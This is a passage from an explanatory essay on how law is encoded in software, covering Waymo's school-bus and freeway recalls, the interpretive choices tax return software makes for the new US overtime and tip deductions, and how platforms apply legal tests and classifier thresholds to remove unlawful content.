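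In the first known case, on 22 September, a Waymo car slowed to 5 mph and then drove on before a school bus's stop arm had retracted. Waymo's engineers identified the cause in October, and the company updated all 3,067 affected systems between 5 and 17 November. By then, police had issued 12 citations that Waymo linked to the fault. Nobody was hit. On 2 December, Waymo's Safety Board decided on a recall after reviewing information that included how often human drivers pass school buses illegally. That comparison helps to judge the danger, but it has no bearing on what the law requires and would fail as a driver's defence in court.

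NHTSA had opened an inquiry in October 2025. It asked about the cars' performance and about how Waymo had designed the system to comply with school-bus laws, which meant asking how the company had interpreted those laws in code. Tanya Topka, who directs the agency's Office of Defects Investigation, later wrote to Waymo about a letter documenting 19 violations of Texas and Austin law. She asked whether the company had stopped operating at the times requested in the letter, had a fix, and would file a recall.

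The fix does not seem to have been enough. The NTSB, the federal board that investigates transport accidents, is examining incidents that happened in Austin after the recall, on 12 and 14 January 2026. On 9 November 2026 NHTSA opened a further inquiry, covering 2,895 vehicles, into whether the remedy had worked. Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents happened after November 2025, when Waymo said it had finished updating the cars. NHTSA has yet to determine why. The remaining fault may have little to do with how the software ranks rules, because a car can rank the right rule first and still fail to recognise that it applies.

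### Who gets the ticket

Until 1 July 2026, police in California could do little about a driverless car that broke a traffic law, because a citation had to go to a licensed person. In San Bruno in 2025, officers watched a Waymo make an illegal U-turn in front of them but had no driver to cite. A state law known as AB 1777 now allows an officer who sees an apparent violation to issue a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance" to the manufacturer. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles chose the manufacturer because it is "the entity responsible for correcting the behavior", a spokesperson explained in the Miami Herald's *Robotaxis that violate California rules of the road will soon be ticketed*.

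Unlike an ordinary traffic ticket, the notice carries no fine of its own and puts no points on anyone's licence. The manufacturer must respond within 72 hours, according to Inside Global Tech, a law firm's blog. If the case is serious enough for priority review, the deadline is 24 hours, according to KTVU's *Autonomous vehicles will start getting traffic tickets on California streets*. The DMV then investigates and decides what the company must fix. If the company can't correct the problem, or the violations continue, the DMV may restrict or suspend its permit.

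California mainly penalises a failure to fix the software. This makes some sense for a fleet, because if ten Waymos roll through a stop sign, the cause may be a single setting, whereas ten human drivers would each be at fault. A fine of a few hundred dollars would also matter little to Waymo, but losing its permit would close its business in the state. The drawback is that the company may pay nothing for an isolated violation, even when a human driver would have been fined.

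Tesla owners who use the supervised version of Full Self-Driving are still the legal drivers, so an officer can ticket them if the software rolls through a stop sign.

The notice procedure also changes who interprets the traffic rules. A human driver can contest a ticket before a judge, who may have to decide what the rule means, whereas a notice goes to the DMV. If Waymo's cars regularly cross a solid line to pass delivery vans and the DMV accepts the company's explanation, that practice will stand in California without a court having considered it. Other manufacturers and the people who share the road with the cars would benefit from knowing the DMV's view, but they will learn of it only if the DMV or the company makes it public.

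Before it grants a permit for public use, the California DMV must be satisfied that the system poses no "unreasonable risk", a term its regulations do not define. Applicants must also submit a safety case, an evidence-based account of why the system is safe, that covers at least 14 subjects. The DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* explains that no single overarching safety standard exists for these systems, so the department has manufacturers state which standards and methods they applied rather than prescribing one itself. The manufacturer chooses the standards and methods, and the DMV then judges whether the result is good enough.

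### Off the freeways

The DMV used its power to restrict a permit in November 2026. On 9 November, three Waymo cars drove into an active construction closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame. The next day, another tried to get past a traffic break on Highway 280, in which police cars hold back traffic behind them. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) describes the car moving briefly onto the shoulder before police blocked it.

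California's DMV changed Waymo's permit on 11 November to bar its driverless cars from the state's freeways, citing "an imminent hazard to public safety". KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* reports that similar incidents on 18 May had already led to restrictions and corrective measures. They also led to a recall in June, according to CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* reports that the November ban was the second halt to Waymo's freeway rides in California in 2026, and that the company also stopped freeway rides in every other market that had them, although the order covers only California.

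On 19 November Waymo filed two recalls, one over closed freeway lanes and one over the hand signals. Each appears to cover the whole fleet of 4,488 vehicles. The recall documents list eight incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November, in addition to the three on 9 November. They list no collisions or injuries. Waymo had finished updating its cars for hand signals on 6 November. It had no final remedy for the closed lanes by the end of the month, and kept the cars off freeways as an interim remedy.

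These incidents look like malfunctions, because Waymo did not argue that the law allowed its cars into a closed lane. The DMV's order leaves the solution to the company and doesn't specify how many cones close a lane or how a car should recognise a traffic break. It stays in force until Waymo shows that it has taken effective corrective action. Leaving the solution to Waymo is probably the right approach for a malfunction, because the company knows its software far better than the DMV does.

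### The careful and competent driver

Great Britain has tried to set the standard for self-driving vehicles before they arrive. Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a company must take responsibility for how a self-driving vehicle drives. A person in the driving seat is generally immune from prosecution for how the car drives itself. The government can fine the company, order it to make changes, or suspend its authorisation. The Act still needs detailed regulations, and the government aims to bring it fully into force in the second half of 2027.

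The Act requires ministers to publish a statement of safety principles, which must aim for self-driving vehicles to be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". British courts have long experience with similar wording, because a person commits careless driving by falling below the standard expected of a competent and careful driver. A court can apply that test by looking at what the driver did.

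Applied to a fleet, the phrase could mean that the fleet as a whole should cause no more harm than careful drivers would over the same distance, or that each manoeuvre should be one a careful driver might make. Waymo says its cars have 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers. If that figure is right, the fleet may do well on the first reading even while it passes stopped school buses, which no careful driver would do. The first reading saves more lives if a company has to choose where to spend its engineers' time. The second fits better with how people think about traffic law, and a parent at a bus stop is entitled to rely on it. The statement of principles could and probably should require both.

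The Act also accepts that no system will obey every traffic rule all the time. A vehicle counts as travelling legally if the risk of its committing a traffic infraction is acceptably low. Ministers and their officials will have to decide what risk is acceptable, and whether a deliberate breach counts the same as an accidental one. In a 2018 consultation, the Law Commissions, which advise on law reform in Britain, had asked whether self-driving cars should ever mount the pavement, exceed the speed limit or edge forward through pedestrians who will not move.

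### Who chooses the numbers

Regulators can take such choices back. NHTSA did so with the rolling stop, where its intervention required cars to stop fully at stop signs. UN Regulation No. 157, which many countries outside the United States apply to automated lane-keeping systems, sets minimum following gaps in a table. At 60 km/h the gap is 1.6 seconds, or about 27 m. With the first set of values in the example above, the RSS formula would allow 17 m at that speed, but a manufacturer subject to the regulation can't use that figure.

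Mostly, though, regulators have acted after cars broke a rule, as with California's notices, the freeway order and the school-bus recall. In each case, the manufacturer designed the correction. For example, Waymo decided how its cars would rank a stop arm against an obstructed bus, and NHTSA is now examining whether that worked.

Leaving the design to the company is sensible when everyone agrees what the car should have done, but harder to defend when the choice favours some road users over others. A short following gap saves the passengers time and lets more cars use the road, but the driver in front bears part of the risk. A car that waits two minutes before crossing a solid line holds up traffic behind it, while one that waits two seconds endangers oncoming traffic. A public body ought to set these numbers, as the UN regulation does, or at least see them before the cars are on the road.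 California already requires manufacturers to describe their safety methods to get a permit. It could also ask them for the following gap their cars keep, any margin they allow above the speed limit, and how long a car waits before crossing a solid line.

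## Coding tax law into return software

Income tax looks much easier to code than driving. Tax software doesn't have to make split-second decisions, tax agencies publish forms with numbered lines, and the statute often supplies the numbers that a car maker has to choose. For example, a new US deduction for overtime pay has a limit of $12,500 for a single person and shrinks by $100 for every $1,000 of income above $150,000. Any two programmers should agree that a single person with $12,500 of qualifying overtime and an income of $170,000 can deduct $10,500.

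According to *A Rule of Persons, Not Machines* (Pasquale, 2019), TurboTax, the leading US return program, turns a mass of tax law into a series of questions, and its lawyers and engineers have to interpret the statute to write them. They may not agree on which pay qualifies.

### "Ordinary and necessary" in a box

A self-employed person in the United States may deduct the "ordinary and necessary" expenses of a business. Courts have long read "necessary" loosely, as appropriate and helpful, while "ordinary" roughly means common in that line of work. Suppose a dog walker spends $900 on waterproof jackets and boots and enters the amount in a box marked "supplies". The tax software deducts $900, but the deduction would probably fail in court because courts usually treat clothes that someone could also wear off duty as a personal expense.

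The program has left the legal question to the user, as the bankruptcy tools did with "undue hardship". Asking "Were these expenses ordinary and necessary?" would change little, because the dog walker would sincerely tick yes. A better question would be whether the clothes are suitable for everyday wear, which the dog walker can answer. But to write questions like this, the software company has to choose which facts decide the matter. It can take them from court decisions for an old provision, but no decisions have interpreted a new one.

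### From enactment to screen

Congress created deductions for tips and overtime on 4 July 2025 and backdated them to the start of the year. The same law made more than 100 changes to the tax code, according to the *Objectives Report to Congress* (2026) by the National Taxpayer Advocate, whose office represents taxpayers within the Internal Revenue Service (IRS). Before the filing season, the IRS had to reprogram its systems, design a new form called Schedule 1-A, issue guidance and coordinate with software companies.

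| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 4 July 2025 | The deductions become law |
| 7 August | The IRS announces that the 2025 wage forms will not change |
| 22 September | The Treasury and the IRS propose a list of tipped occupations |
| 5 November | The IRS waives penalties for employers that do not report the new amounts separately |
| 21 November | The IRS explains how workers can calculate the deductions |
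| 26 January 2026 | The filing season opens |
| 10 April | The Treasury and the IRS release the final rules on tips |
| 15 April | Most returns are due |

On 21 November, the IRS issued *Guidance for Individual Taxpayers who received Qualified Tips or Qualified Overtime Compensation* (2025), its first detailed guidance on overtime, according to the accounting firm EY (2025). Developers then had about nine weeks before people began to file.

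The deduction covers overtime pay that the Fair Labor Standards Act requires, to the extent that it exceeds the worker's regular rate. The Act generally requires employers to pay at least one and a half times the regular rate for hours beyond 40 in a week. Someone on $20 an hour who earns $30 for an overtime hour can therefore deduct $10 of it. But employers did not have to report this amount on the 2025 W-2 wage form, so the program had to get it from the worker.

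### An electrician's double time

Suppose an electrician earned $40 an hour in 2025, and a union contract provided $80 for each hour beyond 40 in a week. The electrician worked 250 overtime hours that year and earned $20,000 for them. Of this, $10,000 is pay at the regular rate, $5,000 is the extra half-time pay that federal law requires, and the remaining $5,000 comes from the contract.

On one reading of the statute, the electrician can deduct all $10,000 of the overtime pay above the regular rate. On the other, the word "required" limits the deduction to the $5,000 premium that federal law makes the employer pay. The IRS adopted the narrower reading, with an example that uses the same $20,000. That reading fits the text better, because the broader one makes "required" almost redundant. But in March 2026 the IRS's *What to know about the No Tax on Overtime deduction* (2026) told the public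 that "you may deduct the pay that exceeds your regular rate of pay". A developer working from that sentence alone would have coded the broader reading.

If the electrician is single and pays tax at 22% on this part of the income, the program's method has these effects:

| What the program deducts | Deduction | Tax saved |
|---|---|---|
| The premium that federal law requires | $5,000 | $1,100 |
| All overtime pay above the regular rate | $10,000 | $2,200 |
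| One third of overtime pay, as for time and a half | $6,667 | $1,467 |
| All overtime pay, up to the limit | $12,500 | $2,750 |

Deducting a third of double-time pay, or all of it, is a mistake. The two readings of the statute differ by $1,100. After *Loper Bright*, the electrician could claim $10,000 and ask a court to reject the IRS's reading, though few people would go to court over $1,100.

State overtime rules can also cause errors. California requires overtime pay after eight hours in a day, so someone there who works four ten-hour shifts may earn eight hours of overtime pay without working more than 40 hours that week. None of that overtime pay is deductible if only state law requires it.

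The program also needs to know whether the federal Act entitles the worker to overtime, which the IRS says depends on the person's occupation, activities and earnings. Workers whose employers did not report the figure had to make "a reasonable effort" to find out, for instance by asking the employer. A return program can reduce this to a question about whether the worker is exempt. The home-care worker in the earlier payroll example would probably answer with whatever the payroll package had decided. If the package had wrongly classed the worker as an exempt companion, the tax return would repeat the error.

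### What the programs told people

The large products followed the IRS, at least in their help pages. FreeTaxUSA's *What Do I Enter for Deductible Overtime Compensation?* told users to divide a year's overtime pay by three, or by four if they had earned double time, so the electrician still had to notice which divisor applied. FreeTaxUSA's *How much overtime should I enter for the overtime deduction?* warned that workers covered only by state rules do not qualify. TurboTax described the deductible part as the "half" in time-and-a-half pay.

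Even a check for typing errors can introduce a legal test. In *Overtime Validation Bug (Desktop Version)* (HotToddy, 2026), a customer on TurboTax's support forum reported that the program would not file a return electronically because the overtime deduction exceeded a third of the wages in Box 1 of the W-2. That ceiling is sensible for total pay, since someone who worked only overtime at time and a half would earn a third of their pay as premium, but Box 1 leaves out pre-tax retirement contributions. In the customer's example, a worker earns $100,000, including a $33,333 premium, and puts $23,000 into a retirement plan. Box 1 then shows $77,000, and the premium is 43% of it.

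The IRS's guidance contains no such test. A respondent on the forum defended the use of Box 1, then questioned whether the customer, who had wage forms with two different employer numbers, had worked any overtime. If the account is right, the program blocked the return under a rule that no tax authority had adopted. The customer's overtime claim may well have been wrong, and a check like this would rarely stop a valid return because few people earn so much of their income from overtime.

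### Turning "customarily and regularly" into a list

Congress gave the Treasury the job of interpreting the key phrase in the tip deduction. The deduction is for people in occupations that "customarily and regularly" received tips by the end of 2024, and the Treasury had 90 days to list those occupations. The IRS's *Occupations That Customarily and Regularly Received Tips; Definition of Qualified Tips* (2026) explains how officials chose them. They consulted dictionaries and federal wage law, then examined 2023 tax returns to see what share of people in each occupation had reported at least $100 in tips that year. They identified people's occupations from what they had written beside their signatures. They also used survey data, because the returns they examined covered only employees.

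Some commenters asked why the threshold was $100 a year when federal wage law uses $30 a month, or $360 a year. Others asked what evidence was enough to put an occupation on the list. Programmers also set a threshold when they picked a tolerance for speeding tickets. But the Treasury had a mandate from Congress, published its proposal, received 322 written comments and explained its decision.

A list suits software because the program can show it as a menu. However, the final list came out five days before most returns were due, when the IRS (2026) was already paying refunds. It added floral designers, visual artists and gas pump attendants. A florist who filed in February would have found no matching occupation in a program that followed the proposed list, the only official one available. Two months later that answer was wrong, and the florist could amend the return, as the IRS's *Claiming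 “no tax on tips” deduction* explains.

The Treasury also told people to disregard part of the statute temporarily. The statute excludes tips from certain service businesses, including health care and the performing arts. Many workers could not tell whether their employer was in an excluded category, so the IRS said it would treat everyone in a listed occupation as outside the exclusion until the January after it issues final regulations on which businesses are excluded. Spidell's *Qualified tips deduction final regulation adopted* (2026) notes that the April rules left this relief in place. A program that follows the IRS may therefore allow a musician a deduction that is not allowed under the text of the statute.

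### Twenty-five million overtime claims

More than 25 million people claimed the overtime deduction, although outside estimates had predicted that 15 to 17 million would qualify or benefit. Bangor Daily News (2026), in a report from the Detroit Free Press, gives the average claim as $3,100, which saves $682 at a 22% tax rate. A worker paid time and a half would need $9,300 of overtime pay to claim that much.

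The forecasts may have been too low, but experts also suspected that many claims were mistaken. Schedule 1-A labels the deduction "No Tax on Overtime", which could easily lead someone to enter all their overtime pay. Accounting Today reports that some people may have similarly counted service charges as tips. Nobody knows how many claims were wrong. The IRS reportedly had to tell some of its own employees to amend their returns because their W-2s had misreported their overtime.

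The National Taxpayer Advocate praised the IRS's programming of the new law. *Interim Results of the 2026 Filing Season* (2026), by the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA), reports that six new or modified checks on electronic returns worked as intended. Those checks did not cover tips or overtime, which were still under separate review. A program can also handle a claim as its designers intended even when the worker was not entitled to make it.

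For 2026, employers take over the interpretive work. They must report qualified overtime separately on the W-2, and workers generally can't deduct more than the form shows, according to The Tax Adviser's *IRS updates overtime deduction FAQs, adds reporting details*. If the figure is too low, the worker has to get a corrected form from the employer. This should prevent many of the mistakes people made in 2025. But the employer's payroll software will determine how much of the electrician's double time counts, and the electrician can't choose different software.

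### Who pays for the mistake

If the electrician deducts $10,000 and the IRS allows only $5,000, the electrician owes the unpaid $1,100 in tax plus interest, regardless of who chose the wrong reading. The IRS may add a penalty of 20% of the underpayment, here $220, if it considers the error negligent. The taxpayer can avoid the penalty by showing reasonable cause and good faith. That depends on all the circumstances, above all on how hard the taxpayer tried to work out the right tax. An honest misunderstanding can qualify if it was reasonable given the taxpayer's knowledge and experience. An isolated mistake in copying a figure can also qualify.

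Taxpayers have tried blaming the software, mostly without success. In *Bunney v. Commissioner* (2000), the US Tax Court upheld a negligence penalty and said that tax software is "only as good as the information one inputs into it". The couple in *Lam v. Commissioner* (2010) compared themselves to Timothy Geithner, then Treasury Secretary, who had used TurboTax and made mistakes on his taxes. The court found that the couple, not the program, was at fault.

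In 2011, Kurt Olsen avoided a penalty in Tax Court, though he still owed the tax, after an entry error in his tax software left income off his return. The income was reported to him on a type of form he had not dealt with before, and he had bought a more advanced version of the software to handle it. The court accepted that he had made an isolated mistake while trying to get the return right. It decided *Olsen* under a simplified procedure for small cases, and other taxpayers cannot cite such decisions as precedent.

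No court in these cases found that the program had applied the law incorrectly. An electrician who entered every figure correctly but relied on a program that applied the wrong fraction would have a stronger argument than Bunney or the Lams, though winning would remove only the penalty. The electrician would need to prove which questions the program had displayed and how it had calculated the deduction, which is difficult without saved screens or access to the code.

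Human tax preparers face penalties of their own for taking unreasonable positions. US law defines a return preparer as someone who prepares returns for pay, and it excludes anyone who gives only mechanical help, such as typing. In 1985 rulings, the IRS treated some computer services as preparers because their programs made substantive tax decisions. By that reasoning, a program that decides how much double time counts gives much more than mechanical help. But the IRS has not generally treated makers of consumer software as preparers, and the Tax Court has tended to see their programs as tools that taxpayers use.

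Vendors' guarantees cover part of the loss. TurboTax has long promised to reimburse penalties and interest caused by an error in its calculations, but not the tax itself. The electrician might recover the $220 and the interest if the program's code contained the wrong fraction, but the company could call it a user error if the electrician had picked the wrong divisor from a help page. It is unclear whether a mistaken reading of a statute counts as a calculation error. Pasquale warns that restrictive terms of service can prevent users of legal software from getting compensation when it misleads them.

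### Official answers that people cannot rely on

Someone who distrusts a company's interpretation may turn to the IRS's own tools, such as the Interactive Tax Assistant, which asks a series of questions and then gives an answer. Lawsky explains in *The Automated Legal Guidance Effect* that such programs use what the user enters to select text that officials have already written.

In *Automated Agencies*, Blank and Osofsky (2023) surveyed such tools across the US government and interviewed the officials responsible for some of them. They found that the tools sometimes present unsettled law as unambiguous, add the agency's own gloss and leave out exceptions. In *Simplexity* (2025), they use the title term for this practice, in which the government explains the law as if it were simple without changing the complicated law underneath. The IRS's sentence about pay above the regular rate fits that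 description well.

If simplification makes an official answer too generous, the taxpayer claims a deduction and may later have to repay the tax. If it makes the answer too strict, the taxpayer never makes the claim, and the agency is unlikely to discover the error. People with lawyers can check the answer against the statute, but most people have no lawyer, so Blank and Osofsky regard the guidance as binding on them in practice.

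An answer from an IRS online tool generally does not bind the IRS. The statute prevails over an informal explanation, and US courts very rarely hold the government to an official's mistaken statement about the law. Congress requires the IRS to cancel a penalty caused by its own wrong advice, but only when the advice was in writing and answered a specific written request. An online tool's answer may help show reasonable cause if the taxpayer kept a copy. Some officials told Blank and Osofsky that people do not or cannot rely on their tools, and the study found a lack of archives showing what answers a tool gave on a given day.

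Blank and Osofsky recommend that agencies tell users when the law is unsettled, publish the whole decision tree and keep a public record of changes. They would also let people rely on a tool's answers to avoid penalties, and would hold the agency to any general statements that don't depend on the user's answers. Agencies might respond by publishing less or hedging more, but at present the IRS can influence millions of returns with one statement and leave taxpayers to pay if it is wrong.

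These simplifications also reach commercial tax software. Procedurally Taxing, a blog on tax procedure, notes that developers of this software rely on IRS publications and that courts generally do not review such guidance. A taxpayer who switches from the official tool to a commercial program may therefore get the same interpretation of the law.

### Public code in Washington and Paris

The IRS offered its own free return program, Direct File, for two filing seasons. In 2025 it was available in 25 states and handled nearly 300,000 returns, about 0.2% of the national total. That year the IRS published most of the source code, which kept the tax rules separate from the screens. An outsider could therefore trace how the program reached a result, which customers cannot do with TurboTax.

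Direct File was public, but in January 2025 TIGTA warned the head of the program that it allowed taxpayers to submit incorrect returns. The IRS did not offer Direct File in 2026, so taxpayers never used it to claim the deductions for tips or overtime. Anyone may still copy the published code, but they would have to update its tax rules every year.

France's program has a different legal role, because it calculates the bill that the state sends out. Grimmelmann describes how the tax authority, the DGFiP, converts about 3,500 pages of tax code into an amount due from each taxpayer using M, a programming language it designed in 1990. The DGFiP published the M code in 2016 after a dispute over access, but withheld another part of the program that controlled how the calculations ran. Outsiders could therefore read most of the rules but could not reliably reproduce a tax bill.

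Researchers, some of whom also designed Catala, worked out how M behaved and defined it mathematically. They then wrote a new language, M++, to replace the part the DGFiP had withheld, and a compiler called Mlang that handles both languages. They checked the new system against the DGFiP's private test cases, and the authority began moving its own system to Mlang. The tests showed that the new system produced the results the DGFiP expected, but did not show that those results were legally correct.

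Publication exposed how each agency had interpreted the law but gave outsiders no authority over the interpretation. The French researchers were able to change how the state calculates tax only because the DGFiP cooperated. The DGFiP still decides which reading goes into the program, and a French court can reject that reading. In the United States, the IRS could publish Direct File's rules one year and stop offering the program the next.

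If taxpayers had a right to rely on code the IRS publishes, the agency would have to honour the results. It could not bill the electrician $1,100 after publishing a calculator that allowed the $10,000, though it could correct its reading for later years.

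## Judging unlawful content at scale

The American and French tax authorities wrote their own calculators, but legislatures usually leave private companies to decide which online posts are unlawful. Statutes require platforms to remove those posts, often under threat of a fine. The largest platforms have to judge so many posts that software makes most of the decisions.

### House rules and legal judgments

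A platform may remove a post because it breaks the platform's own rules or because it breaks the law. The platform's rules are part of its contract with users. It can rewrite them, and they often forbid lawful content, such as nudity. When a platform judges a post illegal, it applies a law it did not write, and a court can overrule its judgment. Platforms generally enforce their own rules everywhere, but if only German law forbids a post, a platform may hide it just from users in Germany.

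The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires platforms to report their content moderation decisions. According to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026), 99% of decisions in the first half of 2025 enforced platforms' own rules. The share that concerned unlawful posts could still be higher than 1%, because some posts, such as death threats, break both the law and a platform's rules, and a platform that checks its own rules first will record them under those.

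HateAid's *Rights without reach* (2025) describes how platforms steer people towards reporting content under the platform's own rules rather than the law. HateAid, a German group that supports victims of online abuse, found that reporting a threat on Facebook took five clicks under the platform's rules and at least 15 as a breach of the law. A user who chooses the shorter process gives up rights that come with a legal notice, including a confirmation of receipt and a prompt decision that explains how to challenge it.

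HateAid's lawyers also reported 301 posts that they considered very likely illegal, mostly under German criminal law. After reports and complaints, Facebook removed 78% of the reported posts on its platform in 2024 but only 44% in 2025. Its owner, Meta, had relaxed its rules on hateful posts in January 2025, and HateAid points out that this should not have affected the removal of illegal content. The sample is not representative and the posts differed from year to year, but the drop suggests that Facebook was using its own rules to judge whether posts were legal.

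### Five legal tests

| Source of the duty | What the company must decide | Deadline | Main sanction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany's Network Enforcement Act (mostly replaced in 2024) | Is the post "manifestly unlawful", or unlawful in a less obvious way? | 24 hours if manifest, otherwise usually seven days | Fines of up to €50 million |
| *Google Spain* (EU, 2014) | Does a person's privacy outweigh the public's interest in a search result? | None in the ruling | An order from a regulator or court |
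| UK Online Safety Act 2023 | Are there "reasonable grounds to infer" that the content is illegal? | "Swiftly" | Fines of up to £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher |
| EU Digital Services Act | Could a diligent company see the illegality without detailed legal analysis? | No fixed number of hours | Fines of up to 6% of worldwide revenue |
| US Take It Down Act | Is this a valid request to remove an intimate image? | 48 hours | $53,088 per violation |

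Suppose one player writes "I'm going to kill you" to another after a video game. Under the German law, a post was manifestly unlawful if it could be recognized as a crime without in-depth examination. The reviewer therefore had to judge how hard the legal question was before answering it. If the threat was plainly serious, the platform had 24 hours to act. If the answer depended on context, it usually had a week, or longer if it needed to establish facts. Platforms could be fined for failing to run a proper complaints system, so a single wrong decision would not normally lead to a fine.

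*Google Spain* made search engines the first to decide certain privacy claims. Mario Costeja González, a Spanish man, objected that a search for his name led to newspaper notices from 1998 about an auction of his property to pay social security debts. The EU's Court of Justice held that people can ask a search engine to drop such results if the information is "inadequate, irrelevant or no longer relevant, or excessive". Their privacy normally prevails, but the public's interest can outweigh it, for instance because of the person's role in public life. Google has to weigh the two, and a person it turns down can go to a data protection authority or a court. The page's publisher has no right to be heard before Google decides. European regulators agreed on a list of 13 criteria about six months after the ruling. By then, Google was already deciding requests by its own standards.

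The British test is the most detailed. Under the *Online Safety Act 2023*, a platform must treat content as illegal once it has reasonable grounds to infer that the content is illegal. *Part 11 Supplementary and general* defines those grounds. The platform must be able to infer that every element of the offence is present, including the mental elements, and must have no reasonable grounds to infer that a defence would succeed. If a bot wrote the post, the platform considers the state of mind of the person it may assume controls the bot.

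The Act itself makes it an offence to send a threat of death or serious harm if the sender intends the other person to fear that it will be carried out, or is reckless about whether they will. A reviewer who can see that the two players have been joking for an hour has no good reason to infer intent or recklessness, but could easily do so if the sender has added the other player's home address. OSA Network's *Annex D illegal content judgements guidance* says that content alone is not an offence, because the crime is what somebody does with it. The judgment depends on the information reasonably available to the platform, and the Act also allows for the platform's size and for whether a person or a program decides. Two platforms could therefore treat the same words differently and both comply.

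The British regulator Ofcom explained its guidance on these judgments in *Protecting people from illegal harms online* (2024) and consulted on an update in spring 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert (2026). Under Ofcom's codes of practice, a platform that is satisfied its own rules prohibit the type of illegal content in question can check whether a post breaks those rules instead of applying the test. Reviewers then don't have to guess what the poster intended, but a rule broad enough to cover the offence will usually catch some lawful posts too.

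The DSA leaves the definition of illegal content to other EU laws and to the member states. A platform can become liable for a user's post once it knows the post is illegal. A notice gives it that knowledge only if a diligent company could identify the illegality "without a detailed legal examination". The gaming threat might well fail that test, so the platform could leave it up while it looked into the context.

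The Take It Down Act requires much less legal judgment. The person shown in an intimate image can ask a platform to remove it, and the platform must take down the image and any duplicates within 48 hours. The Act covers most websites and apps that host users' content (Orrick, *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online*, 2026). The Federal Trade Commission announced the start of enforcement on 19 May 2026 (FTC, 2026). The platform largely has to take the person's word that there was no consent. The Act's criminal offense has exceptions, such as one for matters of public concern, but the removal duty does not. A journalist who posts an explicit photo as evidence of a politician's misconduct may therefore lose the post without having committed a crime.

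### From a legal test to a threshold

To apply any of these tests to millions of posts, a platform first writes instructions for its reviewers. Reviewers can't observe an intention to frighten, so the instructions must list visible signs of it, such as a named victim, a time or a place. The platform then trains a classifier, a program that scores each new post by how closely it resembles the posts that reviewers removed. If the reviewers misread the law, the classifier learns their mistake. Finally, someone chooses a threshold, and the platform removes all posts that score above it or sends them to a person.

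Suppose 10,000 of a platform's one million posts (1%) are unlawful. Its classifier catches 90% of the unlawful posts and wrongly flags 2% of the lawful ones. If the platform removes everything the classifier flags, it takes down 9,000 unlawful posts and 19,800 lawful ones (2% of 990,000). The classifier labels almost 98% of all posts correctly, yet more than two-thirds of the posts removed are lawful, because lawful posts are so much more common.

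Changing the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. The table adds a cautious setting, which catches 70% of unlawful posts and wrongly flags 0.3% of lawful ones, and an aggressive setting, which catches 97% and wrongly flags 8%. The last three columns give the total cost of both kinds of error for different amounts the platform expects to pay per missed unlawful post, assuming each wrongful removal costs it $1 in complaints and lost goodwill.

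| Setting | Unlawful posts missed | Lawful posts removed | $5 per miss | $20 per miss | $100 per miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 3,000 | 2,970 | **$17,970** | $62,970 | $302,970 |
| Original | 1,000 | 19,800 | $24,800 | **$39,800** | $119,800 |
| Aggressive | 300 | 79,200 | $80,700 | $85,200 | **$109,200** |

At $5 per miss, the cautious setting is cheapest. At $100, the platform saves money by switching to the aggressive one. That setting catches 700 more unlawful posts than the original but removes 59,400 more lawful ones, or about 85 for each extra catch. If a miss costs `m` and a wrongful removal costs `w`, the platform saves money by removing any post whose probability of being unlawful is above `w / (w + m)`. With `m` at $100 and `w` at $1, that threshold is about 1%, so the platform would remove a post it believed 98% likely to be lawful.

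The Take It Down Act can easily produce such a ratio. FTC's *Take It Down Act enforcement starts now* (2026) gives the maximum penalty as $53,088 per violation. If a platform expects the agency to penalise one missed image in 500, each miss costs it about $106 on average. The law firm guide *Covered platforms are you ready to take it down*, from Reed Smith, warns that one complaint can establish a violation if it shows a valid request and an image that is still online. But a platform that removes a lawful image in good faith is immune from liability for doing so. The Act applies only after a request, so the platform is sorting requests rather than every upload, but it has the same reason to remove when in doubt.

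A legislature can move the threshold back by making wrongful removals more expensive too. If each wrongful removal cost the platform $10 instead of $1, the original threshold would again be the cheapest when each miss costs $100.

In this example, human reviewers could check all 28,800 flagged posts in 240 hours at 30 seconds each, but 30 seconds is not long to consider every element of an offence and any possible defence.

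Platforms face less pressure to remove posts where the law penalises a bad system rather than each bad decision, as the DSA does. A company that expects to pay almost nothing for one missed insult has little reason to remove it. HateAid's results fit this. After all the group's complaints and appeals, the platforms had removed 57% of the 301 posts its lawyers thought illegal. The rate was 32% for YouTube and 74% for X.

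### Fair use and Content ID

Copyright holders were the first to get large-scale automatic enforcement, and YouTube publishes figures on how it works. The main legal difficulty is fair use, the US doctrine that allows some copying without permission. Courts weigh the purpose of the use, the nature of the original work, how much of it the user took and the effect on its market. No clip length is always safe, so programmers can't reduce fair use to a maximum length.

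In 2007, Stephanie Lenz posted a 29-second video of her child dancing to a Prince song. Universal, which managed the rights, had YouTube take it down under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, and Lenz sued. In *Lenz v. Universal Music Corp.* (2015), a federal appeals court held that copyright holders must consider fair use in good faith before sending a takedown notice. But a holder who sincerely believes a use is not fair has met this duty, even if the belief is unreasonable. *Incorporating Legal Structure in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) calls the duty largely ineffective as a safeguard because users must prove what the copyright holder was thinking. The court at first suggested that algorithms might be a valid way to consider fair use, but deleted the passage when it amended its opinion in 2016.

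*Lenz* concerns formal notices under the statute, but most copyright claims on YouTube go through Content ID, a system that YouTube runs under its own rules. Approved rights holders supply recordings, and YouTube compares every upload with them. When it finds a match, it automatically blocks the video, tracks its audience or directs its advertising revenue to the rights holder, depending on what the rights holder has chosen. Rights holders choose to collect the revenue in over 90% of claims.

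TorrentFreak's *YouTube Processed 2.5 Billion Content ID Copyright Claims in 2025* gives the figures from the company's latest report:

| Stage in 2025 | Number |
|---|---|
| Content ID claims | 2,502,941,368 |
| Claims that uploaders disputed | 12,840,608 (0.51%) |
| Disputes that uploaders won | 67.42%, or about 8.7 million |
| Further appeals that uploaders won | 75% |
| Claims that reached the last stage, where the rights holder must sue or give up | 10,698 |
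| Lawsuits | Fewer than 1% of those, so at most 106 |

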